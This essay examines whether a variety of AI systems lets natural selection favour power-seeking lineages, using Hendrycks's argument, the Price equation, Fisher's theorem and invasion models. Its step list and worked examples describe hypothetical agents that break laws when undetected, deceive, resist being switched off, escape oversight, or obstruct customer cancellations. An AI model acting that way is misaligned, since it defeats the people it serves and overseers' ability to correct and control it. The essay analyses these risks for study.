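# Does a variety of AI systems feed selection for power-seeking?

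## The argument that variety supplies what selection needs

Natural selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some members leave more copies or descendants than others. Biologists developed the theory for living things. More recently, some AI researchers, philosophers and evolutionary biologists have applied it to AI systems, which developers copy, modify and withdraw in large numbers. Their work bears on whether the world should rely on many different AI systems or a few.

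The argument for having many AI systems is that variety acts as insurance. Large AI models have flaws that their makers have not found. If banks, hospitals and power companies all ran the same model, anyone who discovered such a flaw could exploit it everywhere on the same day. Different systems would probably fail in different ways and at different times. The hedging benefit of variety is the reduction in risk that comes from not depending on a single system. Farmers get a similar benefit from planting several strains of a crop.

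The case against starts from the same fact, that the systems differ. Selection can only act on differences. If every AI system respected the limits on its conduct to the same degree, competition could change whose product sold best, but it could not make the systems as a group less respectful of limits. But if some are readier than others to ignore a limit when doing so is advantageous, and this readiness helps them spread, competition will raise their share. The worry is greatest for power-seeking, a tendency to acquire resources, influence or freedom from oversight beyond what the assigned task allows. Later writers have mostly answered the version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

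### What counts as a lineage

A lineage is a line of AI systems in which later members inherit weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), training data, instructions, code or design from earlier ones. The word applies at four levels, and different things pass down at each.

The widest grouping is the model family, such as OpenAI's successive GPT models. Developers may train a new member from fresh weights, in which case it inherits what surrounds the weights, such as the architecture, datasets and training environments. Hendrycks counts this as inheritance because developers reuse whatever worked last time. A fine-tuned derivative is much closer to its parent. Somebody trains a finished model a little further, on legal documents for example, and the result keeps most of what the parent's weights contained, including undiscovered flaws.

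An agent prompt or scaffold consists of the written instructions and surrounding software that turn a model into an agent with tools, memory and a job. Each new version inherits text and code, and a developer can swap the underlying model for another without ending the lineage. Copying takes almost no effort. Some developers use a program that writes many variants of a prompt, scores them and keeps the best. In an abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels list "evolutionary prompt and model search" among the developments that push AI towards open-ended evolution.

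The loosest kind of lineage is the chatbot persona, a recognisable character with a name, a tone and a set of beliefs that a chatbot takes on in conversation. A persona can persist without any model weights being passed on, if users paste its text into new chats or post transcripts that other people reuse or that end up in later training data.

Hendrycks (2024), in lecture slides also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, names copying, modification and imitation as three routes of inheritance. All three occur in the lineages above, though imitation probably matters most for personas. A single system usually belongs to lineages at several levels, and the level where a trait resides affects how easily it can be removed. If an agent's respect for the law comes from its weights, removing it takes further training, but if it comes from a sentence in the prompt, anyone with access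 to the prompt can create a new variant within a minute by deleting that sentence.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in a population. Its members must differ in some trait (variation). Descendants must tend to keep the trait (heritability, which Hendrycks calls retention). Members with different versions of the trait must leave different numbers of copies or descendants (differential reproduction). These conditions don't refer to genes, so Hendrycks can apply them to web browsers and legal systems as readily as to animals. The Price equation, the general formula for how a trait's average changes under selection, doesn't refer to biology either.

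An invented example shows how AI systems could meet all three conditions. A software vendor sells chat agents that handle cancellations for gyms and phone companies. Each client edits its agent's instructions, so the agents vary. Some cancel a subscription on the first request, others offer a discount, and a few keep the customer talking until he gives up. The instructions are heritable because a gym that opens a new branch starts from the ones it already has. Some versions reproduce faster than others because the vendor takes the instructions that retain the most subscribers and makes them the default for every new client. After a year or two, most of the vendor's agents obstruct cancellation, although nobody at the company set out to make them do so.

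The trait that spread in this example was obstinacy, which is unpleasant for customers but falls well short of power-seeking. The direction of selection depended on what the vendor rewarded. If a regulator had fined companies for each obstructed cancellation, the same three conditions would have favoured the agent that cancels at once.

Hendrycks also gives a stricter version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait must be part of the reason some members spread faster. If the obstinate agents had spread only because the gyms that used them happened to be opening more branches, obstinacy would have become more common without any selection for it. An AI product's success therefore does not by itself show that selection favoured its worst habit.

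### Hendrycks's argument step by step

Hendrycks summarises his case in two premises: natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, and it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

1. There will be many AI agents. Hendrycks expects agents to improve gradually, task by task, so that no single system leaps from incompetence to mastery overnight. Many agents can also work in parallel, and armies, companies and private users want different things from them.
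2. The agents will differ. Users will adapt them to their own tasks and attach different side-constraints, that is, limits on how an agent may pursue its goal. One company instructs its agent not to break the law; a less responsible one instructs it not to get caught.
3. Later agents will resemble earlier ones, through any of the routes of inheritance above.
4. Some agents will spread faster than others, because they are more accurate or cheaper, or because they are hard to switch off. With this all three conditions hold, and Hendrycks regards the remaining uncertainty as a matter of how strong selection will be.
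5. Selection will be strong. He names three things that raise its intensity: many varied AIs, fierce economic or international competition, and fast adaptation. The number of generations counts for more than the number of years, and he thinks several generations of AI could fit into a few minutes.
6. Competition will weaken human control over which agents spread. Companies that stop checking their agents' work will move faster than companies that keep checking, so oversight will fall away.
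7. Agents with weaker constraints will generally outperform agents with stronger ones, because they have more options. An agent that can break the law may do so rarely, but it wins on the occasions when breaking the law pays and nobody notices. Deception, self-preservation and power-seeking give similar advantages.
8. The mechanisms that sustain cooperation in nature will not protect people. Reciprocity lasts only while humans have something to offer in return. Kin selection, the favouring of relatives, would lead AIs to favour one another, and group selection would set groups of AIs against outsiders.
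9. The most influential AI agents will therefore be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

The argument depends heavily on step 7. An agent with more options can do no worse than one with fewer, provided that it chooses well and that nobody reacts to the extra options. In commerce, people do react. A buyer may pay more for an agent that will not lie to her, and a company whose agent misjudges the odds of detection pays the fine. Hendrycks accepts that reputation can support cooperation, but he expects it to matter less once AIs are far more capable than the people they deal with. The step therefore needs violations that are profitable and go undetected, and it looks stronger for some imagined future systems than for a chatbot under contract to a bank.

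His historical evidence gives step 6 limited support. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, whereas its successors learned for themselves and are much harder to inspect. In that case, developers did choose performance over transparency. But the history does not include an AI system that spread because it sought power.

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it increases its own propagation, often at the expense of others, regardless of intent. His examples include technologies that addict their users and an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless. This definition is so broad that almost any successful product qualifies, so selection favours selfishness almost automatically. Power-seeking is narrower, and Hendrycks says in his appendix that selfishness does not entail it, because hoarding power can reduce fitness.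 He gives the example of elephants, which evolve to be smaller in places without predators. He argues separately that an agent with more influence and resources will serve its owner better and so be adopted more widely, but a reader can accept the general conclusion about selfishness without accepting this argument.

### Three claims that often run together

People discussing this subject often conflate three claims, each of which can be true even if the next is false: that selection acts on AI systems, that it favours power-seeking, and that adding diversity makes the problem worse.

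Few people dispute that selection acts in some form. Boudry and Friederich (2025), whose *The Selfish Machine* is the main philosophical reply to Hendrycks, agree that AI development can satisfy the minimal definition of natural selection.

Writers disagree about which traits selection would favour in AI systems. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Maarten Boudry argues that evolving AIs need not become selfish or dangerous, because that depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. People who choose which systems to copy might choose docile ones, as breeders of domestic animals did. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that enable escape from it, much as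 antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they write that Boudry shares their view of uncontrolled evolution as a grave threat but disputes how near it is.

The choice between many systems and few depends on the claim about diversity, yet that claim gets the least separate attention. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), an essay on the Müller paper, gives the plainest statement of it in the 2026 debate, which is that every new AI model, however different, adds to the variation that natural selection acts on. This is hard to fault as a statement about variation in general, but a new model that differs from its rivals only in how well it handles Portuguese adds nothing to the variation in power-seeking. That variation increases only if somebody releases a system less constrained than those already in circulation. More developers make it more likely that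 at least one will, and this seems to be the best reason for thinking that diversity increases the danger. If a less constrained lineage is already in circulation, additional constrained lineages give it more competitors.

Hendrycks observes that the rate of adaptation rises with variation, but in the same passage he praises variation for the resilience it provides, citing farmers who plant mixed seed and investors who diversify. The resilience he describes is that of the AI population, which survives shocks better and so propagates more. People who depend on AI systems would also benefit from it when the shock is a software bug. They would have less reason to welcome it if they were trying to shut down a dangerous set of agents and no single measure worked on all of them.

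Elsewhere in the paper he proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs that band together against any one that tries to seize control. It works only while no agent is stronger than the rest combined, and he concedes that the members might collude against humans. Critics of diversity cite him more often than any other author, but he still thinks many AIs with different goals would plausibly endanger people less than one dominant system would.

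Hedging and selection also depend on different kinds of variety. Hedging needs systems whose flaws are unrelated, which usually means different data, different methods and perhaps different developers. Selection can act on any heritable difference that affects how well a system spreads, even a single sentence in a prompt. A market with a thousand agents built on one underlying model could therefore give selection a great deal to act on while providing very little protection against shared flaws.

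### Which evidence bears on which claim

Records of deployed systems can help show whether selection is acting, because they can show which families, derivatives and scaffolds gained users, copies or computing power. Growth figures alone establish only that some systems reproduce more than others, so the records must also show that descendants keep the traits of the systems they came from. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to directly assess this capacity to evolve, and to examine both the model and the whole agentic system around it.

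Mathematical models can partly answer whether selection favours power-seeking. Soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), criticised it for relying on verbal argument when evolutionary biology and economics have plenty of formal models. Some formal models of selection among AIs now exist. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Szentes (2024) asks when ordinary market forces would contain the spread of a few machines whose software has gone slightly wrong. Such models can show that selection favours power-seeking under stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments test how language-model agents behave, but only in settings that the experimenters design. Researchers can also observe personas spreading among real users, where the conditions are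 realistic but uncontrolled.

The effect of added diversity is the hardest to observe, because researchers would have to compare populations that differ in variety and little else. They can do this with simulations and laboratory populations, but there is only one deployed AI ecosystem. The mortgage market before 2008 is a partial substitute. Researchers can study whether lenders with looser standards drew business away from stricter ones, and whether having more competitors made this worse. People ran those lenders, so the findings would apply to AI systems only by analogy.

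## Measuring selection with the Price equation and Fisher's theorem

A population of AI systems can become more power-seeking on average in two ways. The more power-seeking lineages may gain share, or developers may change the lineages themselves, for instance by retraining them. The argument against variety concerns the gain in share, so testing it requires separating the two. The Price equation does this. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) presented the equation and illustrated its use outside genetics with a class of students whose chances of passing a course vary with their IQ.

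### Deriving the equation

The derivation follows a population of AI lineages for one generation, which might be a month or a release cycle. Each lineage starts with a share q of the population and a power-seeking score z, which could be the fraction of test tasks in which its agents acquire access or resources that the task doesn't need. Its fitness w is the number of copies running at the end of the generation for each copy running at the start. Δz is its descendants' score minus its own. E is the average across lineages, weighted by q. The derivation has four steps.

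1. The mean score at the start is z̄ = E(z), and the mean fitness is w̄ = E(w).
2. A lineage that grows faster than average gains share. Its new share is q × w/w̄.
3. Its descendants score z + Δz, so the new mean score is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄.
4. Subtracting the old mean leaves (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄. Statisticians call E(wz) − w̄z̄ the covariance of w and z.

The change in the mean score is therefore

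Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Covariance is positive when lineages with high scores tend to have high fitness, and negative when they tend to have low fitness. The selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is how much the mean score would change if every descendant kept its parent's score. The transmission term, E(wΔz)/w̄, is the average change in score from parent to descendant, weighted by fitness. Gardner (2020) stresses in *Price's equation made clear* that the equation follows from the definitions, without assumptions about genes or how members of the population compete.

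### Three lineages over one generation

The numbers below are illustrative. Lineage A is the most constrained and the most common. Lineage C is the most power-seeking and grows fastest.

| Lineage | Share now | Power-seeking score | Fitness | Share one generation later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.556 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.306 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.139 |

Mean fitness is 1.08 and the mean score is 0.230. The average of fitness times score is 0.279, so the covariance is 0.279 − 1.08 × 0.230 = 0.0306, and dividing by 1.08 gives a selection term of 0.028. If descendants score exactly what their parents scored, the mean rises from 0.230 to 0.258 in one generation. The mean rises because C grows from 10% of the population to about 14%, while A's share falls by almost as much. No lineage becomes more power-seeking.

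Now suppose that developers retrain all three lineages and cut every score by 0.03 per generation. The transmission term is then −0.03, which slightly outweighs the selection term, so the mean falls to 0.228. If only C's developer retrained, it would have to cut C's score from 0.8 to about 0.6 to get the same mean.

C starts the next generation with a bigger share, so if the fitness values stay the same, the selection term grows to 0.035 and the same cut of 0.03 no longer cancels it. After six generations C would make up half of the population. If developers hold the average steady this year with a fixed amount of retraining, the same amount may not be enough next year.

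### Telling selection from retraining

A rising average doesn't show that selection is at work. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020), the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle illustrates this by simulating populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each singer learns from five singers in the previous generation, and the trait is how unpredictable a song is.

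In one of Nettle's simulations, singers with simpler songs attract more learners, so selection makes songs simpler. In another, learners pick their teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious, so songs become simpler without selection. In the last, virtuosos with complicated songs attract the most learners, so selection favours complexity, but the learners' simplifications more than offset it. The graphs of average complexity look almost identical in all three cases.

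A chart showing that AI agents have become more power-seeking over several years would be ambiguous in the same way. Customers may have moved to the more power-seeking lineages, or every developer may have adopted a training method that makes agents more inclined to acquire permissions, in which case variety played no part. If there were only one AI lineage, the covariance would be zero, because there would be no other lineage for it to outgrow. The transmission term would remain, and a developer could still make that lineage more power-seeking with each release.

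The split also depends on which unit the observer counts. Suppose the company behind lineage A tries a hundred versions of its agent's prompt, keeps the one that retains the most customers, and finds that it is the pushiest. An observer counting model families would put this change in the transmission term, because it happened within A, while one counting prompts would put it in the selection term, because a hundred lineages competed. The total change is the same either way. Gardner describes a similar choice in biology, where researchers can divide one covariance into a part between groups and a part within them.

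### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, and he compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. A simple version comes straight out of the Price equation. Let the trait z be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so if descendants are exactly as fit as their parents,

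Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

In the three-lineage example, the variance of fitness is 0.0216. Dividing it by the mean fitness, 1.08, gives 0.02, so mean fitness rises to 1.10. Since a variance can't be negative, mean fitness can't fall, and it rises or stays the same until only the fittest lineage remains. In the example that would be C, and the population would then grow by half each generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the same formula before turning to AI systems that design their successors. In Harris's model, fitness is the amount of computing that people allot to a program's descendants.

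The restriction to faithful copying matters because mean fitness can fall when descendants differ from their parents, as Harris shows. A very fit type whose offspring are mostly defective can lose to a less fit type whose offspring nearly all function. Biologists call this effect survival of the flattest and have confirmed it in viruses. An AI agent that performs very well under one finely tuned prompt but badly after any edit would have the same disadvantage.

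The environment also has to stay constant. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that Fisher meant only the part of the change in average fitness that natural selection causes, with everything else held at its starting value. For decades most biologists had read him as claiming that the average fitness of a species always rises, and had then found cases in which it didn't. (Fisher's own version uses only the genetic variance that adds up gene by gene.) Selection improves a population's fit to conditions that then change, partly because the population has changed, and Price concluded that mean fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise.

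In *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Frank and Slatkin (1992) describe a case closely relevant to AI, in which birds compete for territory. Birds that are more aggressive than the others get more land and lay more eggs, so selection raises aggressiveness. But the total amount of land is fixed, so when every bird becomes more aggressive, the average bird has no more land and lays no more eggs than before.

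Three AI lineages competing for a fixed supply of chips would be in the same position. Their mean fitness would be exactly 1 in every generation, because the total number of copies would stay constant. The shares would still shift as in the table, and the mean power-seeking score would still rise from 0.230 to 0.258. Someone who tracked only the total number of copies would miss this change.

Hendrycks's observation that adaptation is faster when there is more variation is a loose statement of Fisher's theorem. Like the theorem, it describes an increase in fitness, not in any harmful trait. A population can become fitter because its members are cheaper, more accurate or easier to install.

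### Speed and direction

Fisher's theorem implies little about power-seeking, because mean fitness can rise at the same rate whether power-seeking increases or decreases. Suppose the shares and scores in the table stay the same but the pattern of growth reverses, so that A has a fitness of 1.16, B 1.06 and C 0.66. This might happen if customers started dropping agents that took permissions without authorization. Mean fitness is still 1.08, its variance is still 0.0216, and it still rises to 1.10. But the covariance between fitness and power-seeking is now −0.0306, so the mean power-seeking score falls from 0.230 to 0.202, making the population safer.

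Price also wrote the covariance as a product, which Gardner regards as the clearest restatement of Darwin's original argument:

Cov(w, z) = slope × Var(z)

The slope is that of the line that best predicts fitness from the power-seeking score. In the original example it is 0.69, and the variance of the scores is 0.044. The variance multiplies the slope, so if the variance doubled and the slope stayed the same, selection would move the average twice as fast in the same direction. If the slope were negative, the extra variance would speed up the spread of constrained lineages, and if it were zero, variance would have no effect on the average.

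Of the results here, this one matters most for the choice between many systems and few. People who fear variety implicitly claim that the slope is positive, and they need separate evidence for that. The covariance alone isn't enough, since a given covariance could come from strong pressure on lineages that hardly differ or from weak pressure on lineages that differ a lot. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in a 1973 letter that his equation was less useful than he had thought, because it didn't distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population.

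Adding a lineage can also change the slope. Suppose a fourth lineage, D, enters the original example and takes a tenth of the whole population, all of it from A. D is as constrained as A, with a score of 0.1, but as good a product as C, with a fitness of 1.5. The mean score is still 0.230, and the variance of the scores hasn't changed. The variance of fitness is two thirds higher, so by Fisher's theorem mean fitness rises faster. But the mean power-seeking score rises only to 0.251, instead of 0.258. The population has more variety, and selection for power-seeking is about a quarter weaker because a low-scoring lineage now grows as fast as C.

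The example could just as easily have shown the newcomer making things worse, if it had C's score instead of A's. The effect of extra lineages depends on which combinations of capability and restraint they bring. If every highly capable agent in a market is also reckless, the market will select for recklessness, and the most useful addition would be a capable agent that keeps to its limits.

### Traits that travel together

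The positive covariance in the original example could arise even if customers don't want power-seeking agents. C might be more persistent than A and B, finishing jobs that they abandon. If persistent agents also tend to take extra permissions, customers who choose persistence will get power-seeking too. Power-seeking would then be a correlated trait, which changes because it is tied to another trait under selection.

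The standard method for separating the effects of correlated traits comes from *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983). A researcher records several traits and the fitness of each individual, then regresses fitness on all the traits together. Each trait's coefficient is its selection gradient, which measures the direct pressure on that trait with the others held fixed. The covariance, which biologists call the selection differential, also includes pressure that acts through other traits. Lande and Arnold tried the method on stink bugs and on house sparrows in severe weather.

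*Life history traits and phenotypic selection among sunflower crop–wild hybrids* shows how much results can depend on the method. Seedlings that emerged earlier, stood taller or had longer leaves early in the season were more likely to survive until they flowered. The odds of survival rose about fourfold with each extra centimetre of height or leaf length. When the researchers put all three traits into one regression, only leaf length had a significant gradient. The tall, early seedlings seem to have done well because they also had long leaves.

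The same method would settle a case like that of the gyms whose obstinate chat agents spread only because those gyms were opening more branches. The covariance between obstinacy and fitness would be positive, but the gradient on obstinacy would be near zero if the regression also included each client's rate of expansion.

To get from these gradients to the next generation, biologists use an equation due to Lande. The change in each trait is the sum of a direct part and an indirect part, a split that *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* applies to the flowers of *Brassica rapa*. For power-seeking and persistence it reads

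change in power-seeking = (variance of power-seeking × its gradient) + (covariance of the two traits × the gradient on persistence)

Suppose that customers dislike power-seeking and like persistence, with selection gradients of −0.2 and 0.5 respectively. Let the variance of power-seeking be 0.04 and its covariance with persistence be 0.02. The direct part of the change is −0.008 and the indirect part is +0.010, so power-seeking rises by 0.002 even though customers dislike it. This is perhaps the most worrying form of the selection argument, because it holds even if no buyer wants a power-seeking agent and no violation is profitable. But the two traits must be positively correlated, and only experiments on real agents can show whether they are.

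If selection acts on persistence, a developer who manages to train a persistent agent that leaves permissions alone weakens the covariance between persistence and power-seeking, which reduces indirect selection for power-seeking. If selection favored power-seeking itself, that agent would lose customers.

The method has two weaknesses when applied to AI. First, Lande's equation uses only the variation that parents pass on, and Lande and Arnold distinguish selection within a generation from the response to it in the next. Many users may abandon an agent, but if its maker reuses the same training data for the replacement, the trait returns. Second, the regression can only separate traits that somebody has measured. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) explain that gradients distinguish direct from indirect selection among the measured traits, while the plain covariance can't. AI has many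 unmeasured traits, which would include marketing budgets, integration with office software and the company's reputation, and any of these could be the real reason that a power-seeking lineage is spreading.

### Training in the same terms

So far the transmission term has covered any change in a lineage between versions. In most of biology it averages roughly zero, because mutations arise without regard to what would be useful. AI training, by contrast, is designed to move a model towards higher scores on some measure.

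Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that training and natural selection have the same mathematical form. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation, with a model's parameters in place of an animal's traits, and arrives at

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is the set of parameters. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric M is a matrix that rescales the step in each direction. The bias b covers changes that don't come from the current slope, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise.

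The product Mf comes from the selection term. With one parameter, the covariance is a slope times a variance, as above. With many parameters, it is a vector of slopes multiplied by a matrix of variances and covariances, as in Lande's equation. The bias comes from the transmission term. Frank then shrinks the population until all its members lie close to a single point. The slopes become the gradients used in machine learning, and M no longer has to describe a population but can be any rescaling the algorithm's designer chooses. Plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, uses the force. Adam, a popular refinement, adds momentum and a rescaling that adapts during training.

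In a natural population, M is the variation that exists, so selection can't change a trait that is the same in every member. In gradient training, the algorithm supplies M, so a single model can change even in a direction where no other model differs from it. If the training reward happens to favor acquiring resources, an AI system can become more power-seeking without any competitor. The prompt-testing company makes a similar change by trying variants, which gradient training doesn't need.

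None of this is evidence that training favours power-seeking. Frank says explicitly that the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and the direction of the force depends on the performance measure that developers choose. By itself, the slope of performance with respect to one weight among billions is also no evidence of whether an agent will ask for passwords it doesn't need.

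### An identity that predicts nothing by itself

Critics have long complained that the Price equation is empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues likened it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation makes no prediction but answers that the footballer's explanation would be useful to a child who had never seen the game. On this view, the equation defines selection and clarifies what someone must show to claim that selection occurred. LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, recounts a similar exchange in which Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called the equation a mere tautology, which Frank considers a strength. LaGatta thinks the mathematics yields no biological insight without models or data.

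The critics are right that the equation alone makes no predictions, so it gives no reason to expect power-seeking. It would hold just as exactly if AI systems were becoming more docile every year. The result in the example came entirely from the fitness values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which were assumed without evidence.

Even a careful measurement of the covariance applies only to the generation in which it was made. Biologists call this limitation dynamical insufficiency, and it can matter even when the environment stays the same. With the original shares and scores, suppose that moderately pushy agents do best while extreme ones get banned, so that A has a constant fitness of 1.0, B 1.3 and C 0.7. In the first generation the covariance is negative and the mean power-seeking score falls from 0.230 to 0.220. It falls slightly again in the second. A regulator who measured the covariance in either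 generation would conclude that the market was selecting for restraint. But once C's share is small, the main remaining effect is B displacing A, so the mean starts to rise in the third generation and heads towards B's score of 0.3.

In *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026), Frank reduces the Price equation, Fisher's theorem and back-propagation (the procedure that calculates how much each parameter contributed to a neural network's error) to a single rule of algebra for splitting the change in a product. The split describes the change but doesn't show what caused it. Identifying causes also requires deciding what to hold fixed and asking what would have happened otherwise. For AI systems, the useful question is how a lineage's growth would have differed if its developers had made it less power-seeking and changed nothing else.

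A company could test whether power-seeking makes its own products spread by running two agents side by side that differ only in that trait. An outside observer with usage figures and test scores could compute the covariance between power-seeking and growth, but would have to argue that power-seeking caused the growth. To forecast several generations ahead, either would also need a model of why each lineage grows at its current rate and how that rate changes as the lineage becomes common.

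## When one power-seeking lineage can invade a constrained population

Biologists often forecast how a population will change over several generations by starting with a rare newcomer. Suppose that 99% of the AI agents in a market belong to constrained lineages, which keep to limits on their conduct even when they would gain by breaking them, and 1% belong to a power-seeking lineage that does not keep to such limits. The newcomer invades if its share rises from 1%. Whether it does depends on its growth advantage, s, which is its growth rate minus that of the other lineages.

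### Logistic spread

Let the constrained lineages grow at a rate g per month and the invader at g + s, with s constant. After t months the number of constrained copies has multiplied by e^(gt) and the number of invading copies by e^((g+s)t). The ratio of invaders to the rest has therefore multiplied by e^(st). That ratio is the odds of the invader's share x, so

ln(x/(1 − x)) rises by s every month.

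The rate g cancels out, so the result is the same whether the whole market is growing or shrinking. Over time, the share follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic. Biologists usually write the same rule as a rate of change, s × x × (1 − x). *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* (Király, Varga and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for a rare mutant, with s as the difference between the mutant's fitness and the residents'.

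When a lineage's share grows from 1% to 50%, its odds rise from 1:99 to 1:1. The log of the odds must therefore rise by ln(99), or about 4.6, which takes 46 months if s is 0.1 a month and 9 months if s is 0.5.

| Change in the invader's share | Months at s = 0.1 | Months at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 1% | 46 | 9 |
| 1% to 10% | 24 | 5 |
| 10% to 50% | 22 | 4 |
| 50% to 99% | 46 | 9 |

The invader takes as long to grow from one agent in ten thousand to one in a hundred as it does to grow from there to half the market. If a regulator first notices it at 10%, most of the time before it reaches half has already passed, and at the faster rate about four months remain.

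One possible source of the advantage is that good conduct takes resources. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model lineages that compete for computing power. Their aligned systems spend some of their resources on serving humans, while their self-directed systems put everything into their own replication. If serving humans slows growth by 5% in each cycle of training and deployment, and humans don't favour the systems that do so, s is about 0.05 per cycle. After fifty cycles, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about a thirteenth of its starting value.

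Real growth rates fluctuate. Lo and Zhao show that the log of the odds still rises at the average difference in growth rates, and that a rare type's expected time to overtake a common one is at least as long as the constant-rate formula gives. Harris proves that, among systems that design their successors, one lineage takes over if its long-run growth rate stays above every other lineage's, so a brief burst of growth isn't enough.

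Selection can also be very slow. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of what happens after human control over replication ends, the types differed only slightly in growth, and the median time for a population to come close to its final mix was between 600 and 2,200 cycles. Few people would worry about an invasion that takes centuries, so the argument against variety depends on s being large, not just positive.

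### How a rare variant can die out by chance

The logistic curve treats the invader's numbers as a smooth quantity, which makes little sense when there is only one copy. A new agent prompt may be better than its rivals and still disappear because the only business using it goes bankrupt. *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* recounts how Fisher saw that, while the carriers of a new mutation were still rare, biologists could study them separately from the rest of the population. Each carrier leaves a random number of descendants, and the question is whether the line ever dies out.

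The answer takes a few lines of algebra. Let each copy leave 1 + s copies on average, with the number varying at random in the pattern that statisticians call Poisson. Let P be the chance that a line starting from one copy survives. The line dies out if the lines of all its offspring die out, which for Poisson numbers has probability e^(−(1+s)P). Therefore

1 − P = e^(−(1+s)P)

Taking logs of both sides and dropping the smallest terms gives P + P²/2 ≈ P + sP, so P ≈ 2s. Biologists call this Haldane's formula. A variant with a 5% advantage has only about a 10% chance of surviving.

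Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, prove a more general version of the formula, 2s divided by the variance of the number of offspring, for a broad class of populations of constant size. Their proof follows the newcomer through three phases. In the first, chance determines whether the newcomer survives until it has somewhat more than 1/s copies. After that it almost certainly grows to a visible fraction of the population, and then it almost certainly takes over. With an advantage of 5%, 1/s is 20, so most of the newcomer's risk of dying out comes before it has more than a few dozen copies.

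If twenty independent variants appear, each with an advantage of 5%, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12%. That leaves an 88% chance that at least one takes hold. The chance of at least one taking hold is 41% with five variants and above 99% with fifty. Variety is raw material for selection in the sense that a single favourable variant usually dies out, but a steady supply of them makes invasion close to certain.

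The calculation makes the strong assumption that every variant has the advantage. One variant that starts with twenty copies has the same 88% chance as twenty variants with one copy each, because each starting copy is one attempt. Variety matters because it produces attempts that would not otherwise occur. If one prompt edit in fifty both loosens a limit and speeds up growth, developers would have to make about a thousand edits to produce the twenty variants, and if loosening a limit always slowed growth, no number of edits would produce any.

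The number of copies also tends to vary more for software than for most organisms. Most prompts are probably never reused, while a few end up in thousands of installations. If the variance in the number of copies were 10 instead of 1, each variant would have a 1% chance of surviving, and twenty of them would have only an 18% chance of producing a survivor. But a large company can launch an agent to ten thousand customers in one day, skipping the phase when a variant has few copies and could easily die out by chance. Chance therefore protects a constrained population mainly from prompt edits and small fine-tuned models, and hardly at all from a major release.

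### Aggressors that hold one another back

An invader with a constant advantage eventually takes over the whole population if it survives its early days. But the advantage might shrink as the invader spreads. The classic example is the hawk-dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price developed to explain why fights between males of the same species so often end without serious injury.

Two animals compete for a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a dove backs down if the other animal fights. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or suffering an injury that lowers its payoff by C. When two doves meet, each gets the resource half the time. With V = 2 and C = 10, the average payoffs are as follows.

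| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −4 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction p of the population are hawks, a hawk does better than a dove by (V − pC)/2 on average. A lone hawk among doves has an advantage of nearly 1 per contest. The advantage shrinks as hawks meet each other more often, and it reaches zero when p = V/C, which is 20% here. Above 20%, doves do better, so hawks can invade the population but can't take it over.

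The ceiling only partly protects the doves, since the average payoff at 20% hawks is 0.8, compared with 1 when everyone is a dove. *Rapid environmental change in games* shows that a more valuable prize can leave every player worse off. If C stays at 10 and V rises from 5 to 8, the share of hawks rises from 50% to 80% and the average payoff falls from 1.25 to 0.8. If fights do more damage, the average payoff rises because fewer players risk them.

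Király and colleagues also let fighting ability evolve. They found that the share of hawks multiplied by the cost of losing a fight always equals V, though they had expected that evolution might minimise the cost of fights. As fights become more dangerous, they become rarer in proportion.

The ceiling can fail when V is close to C. In the simulations from *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, populations settled at the predicted share of hawks unless V/C exceeded 0.9. Above that level, the few remaining doves died out by chance, and the all-hawk populations then collapsed.

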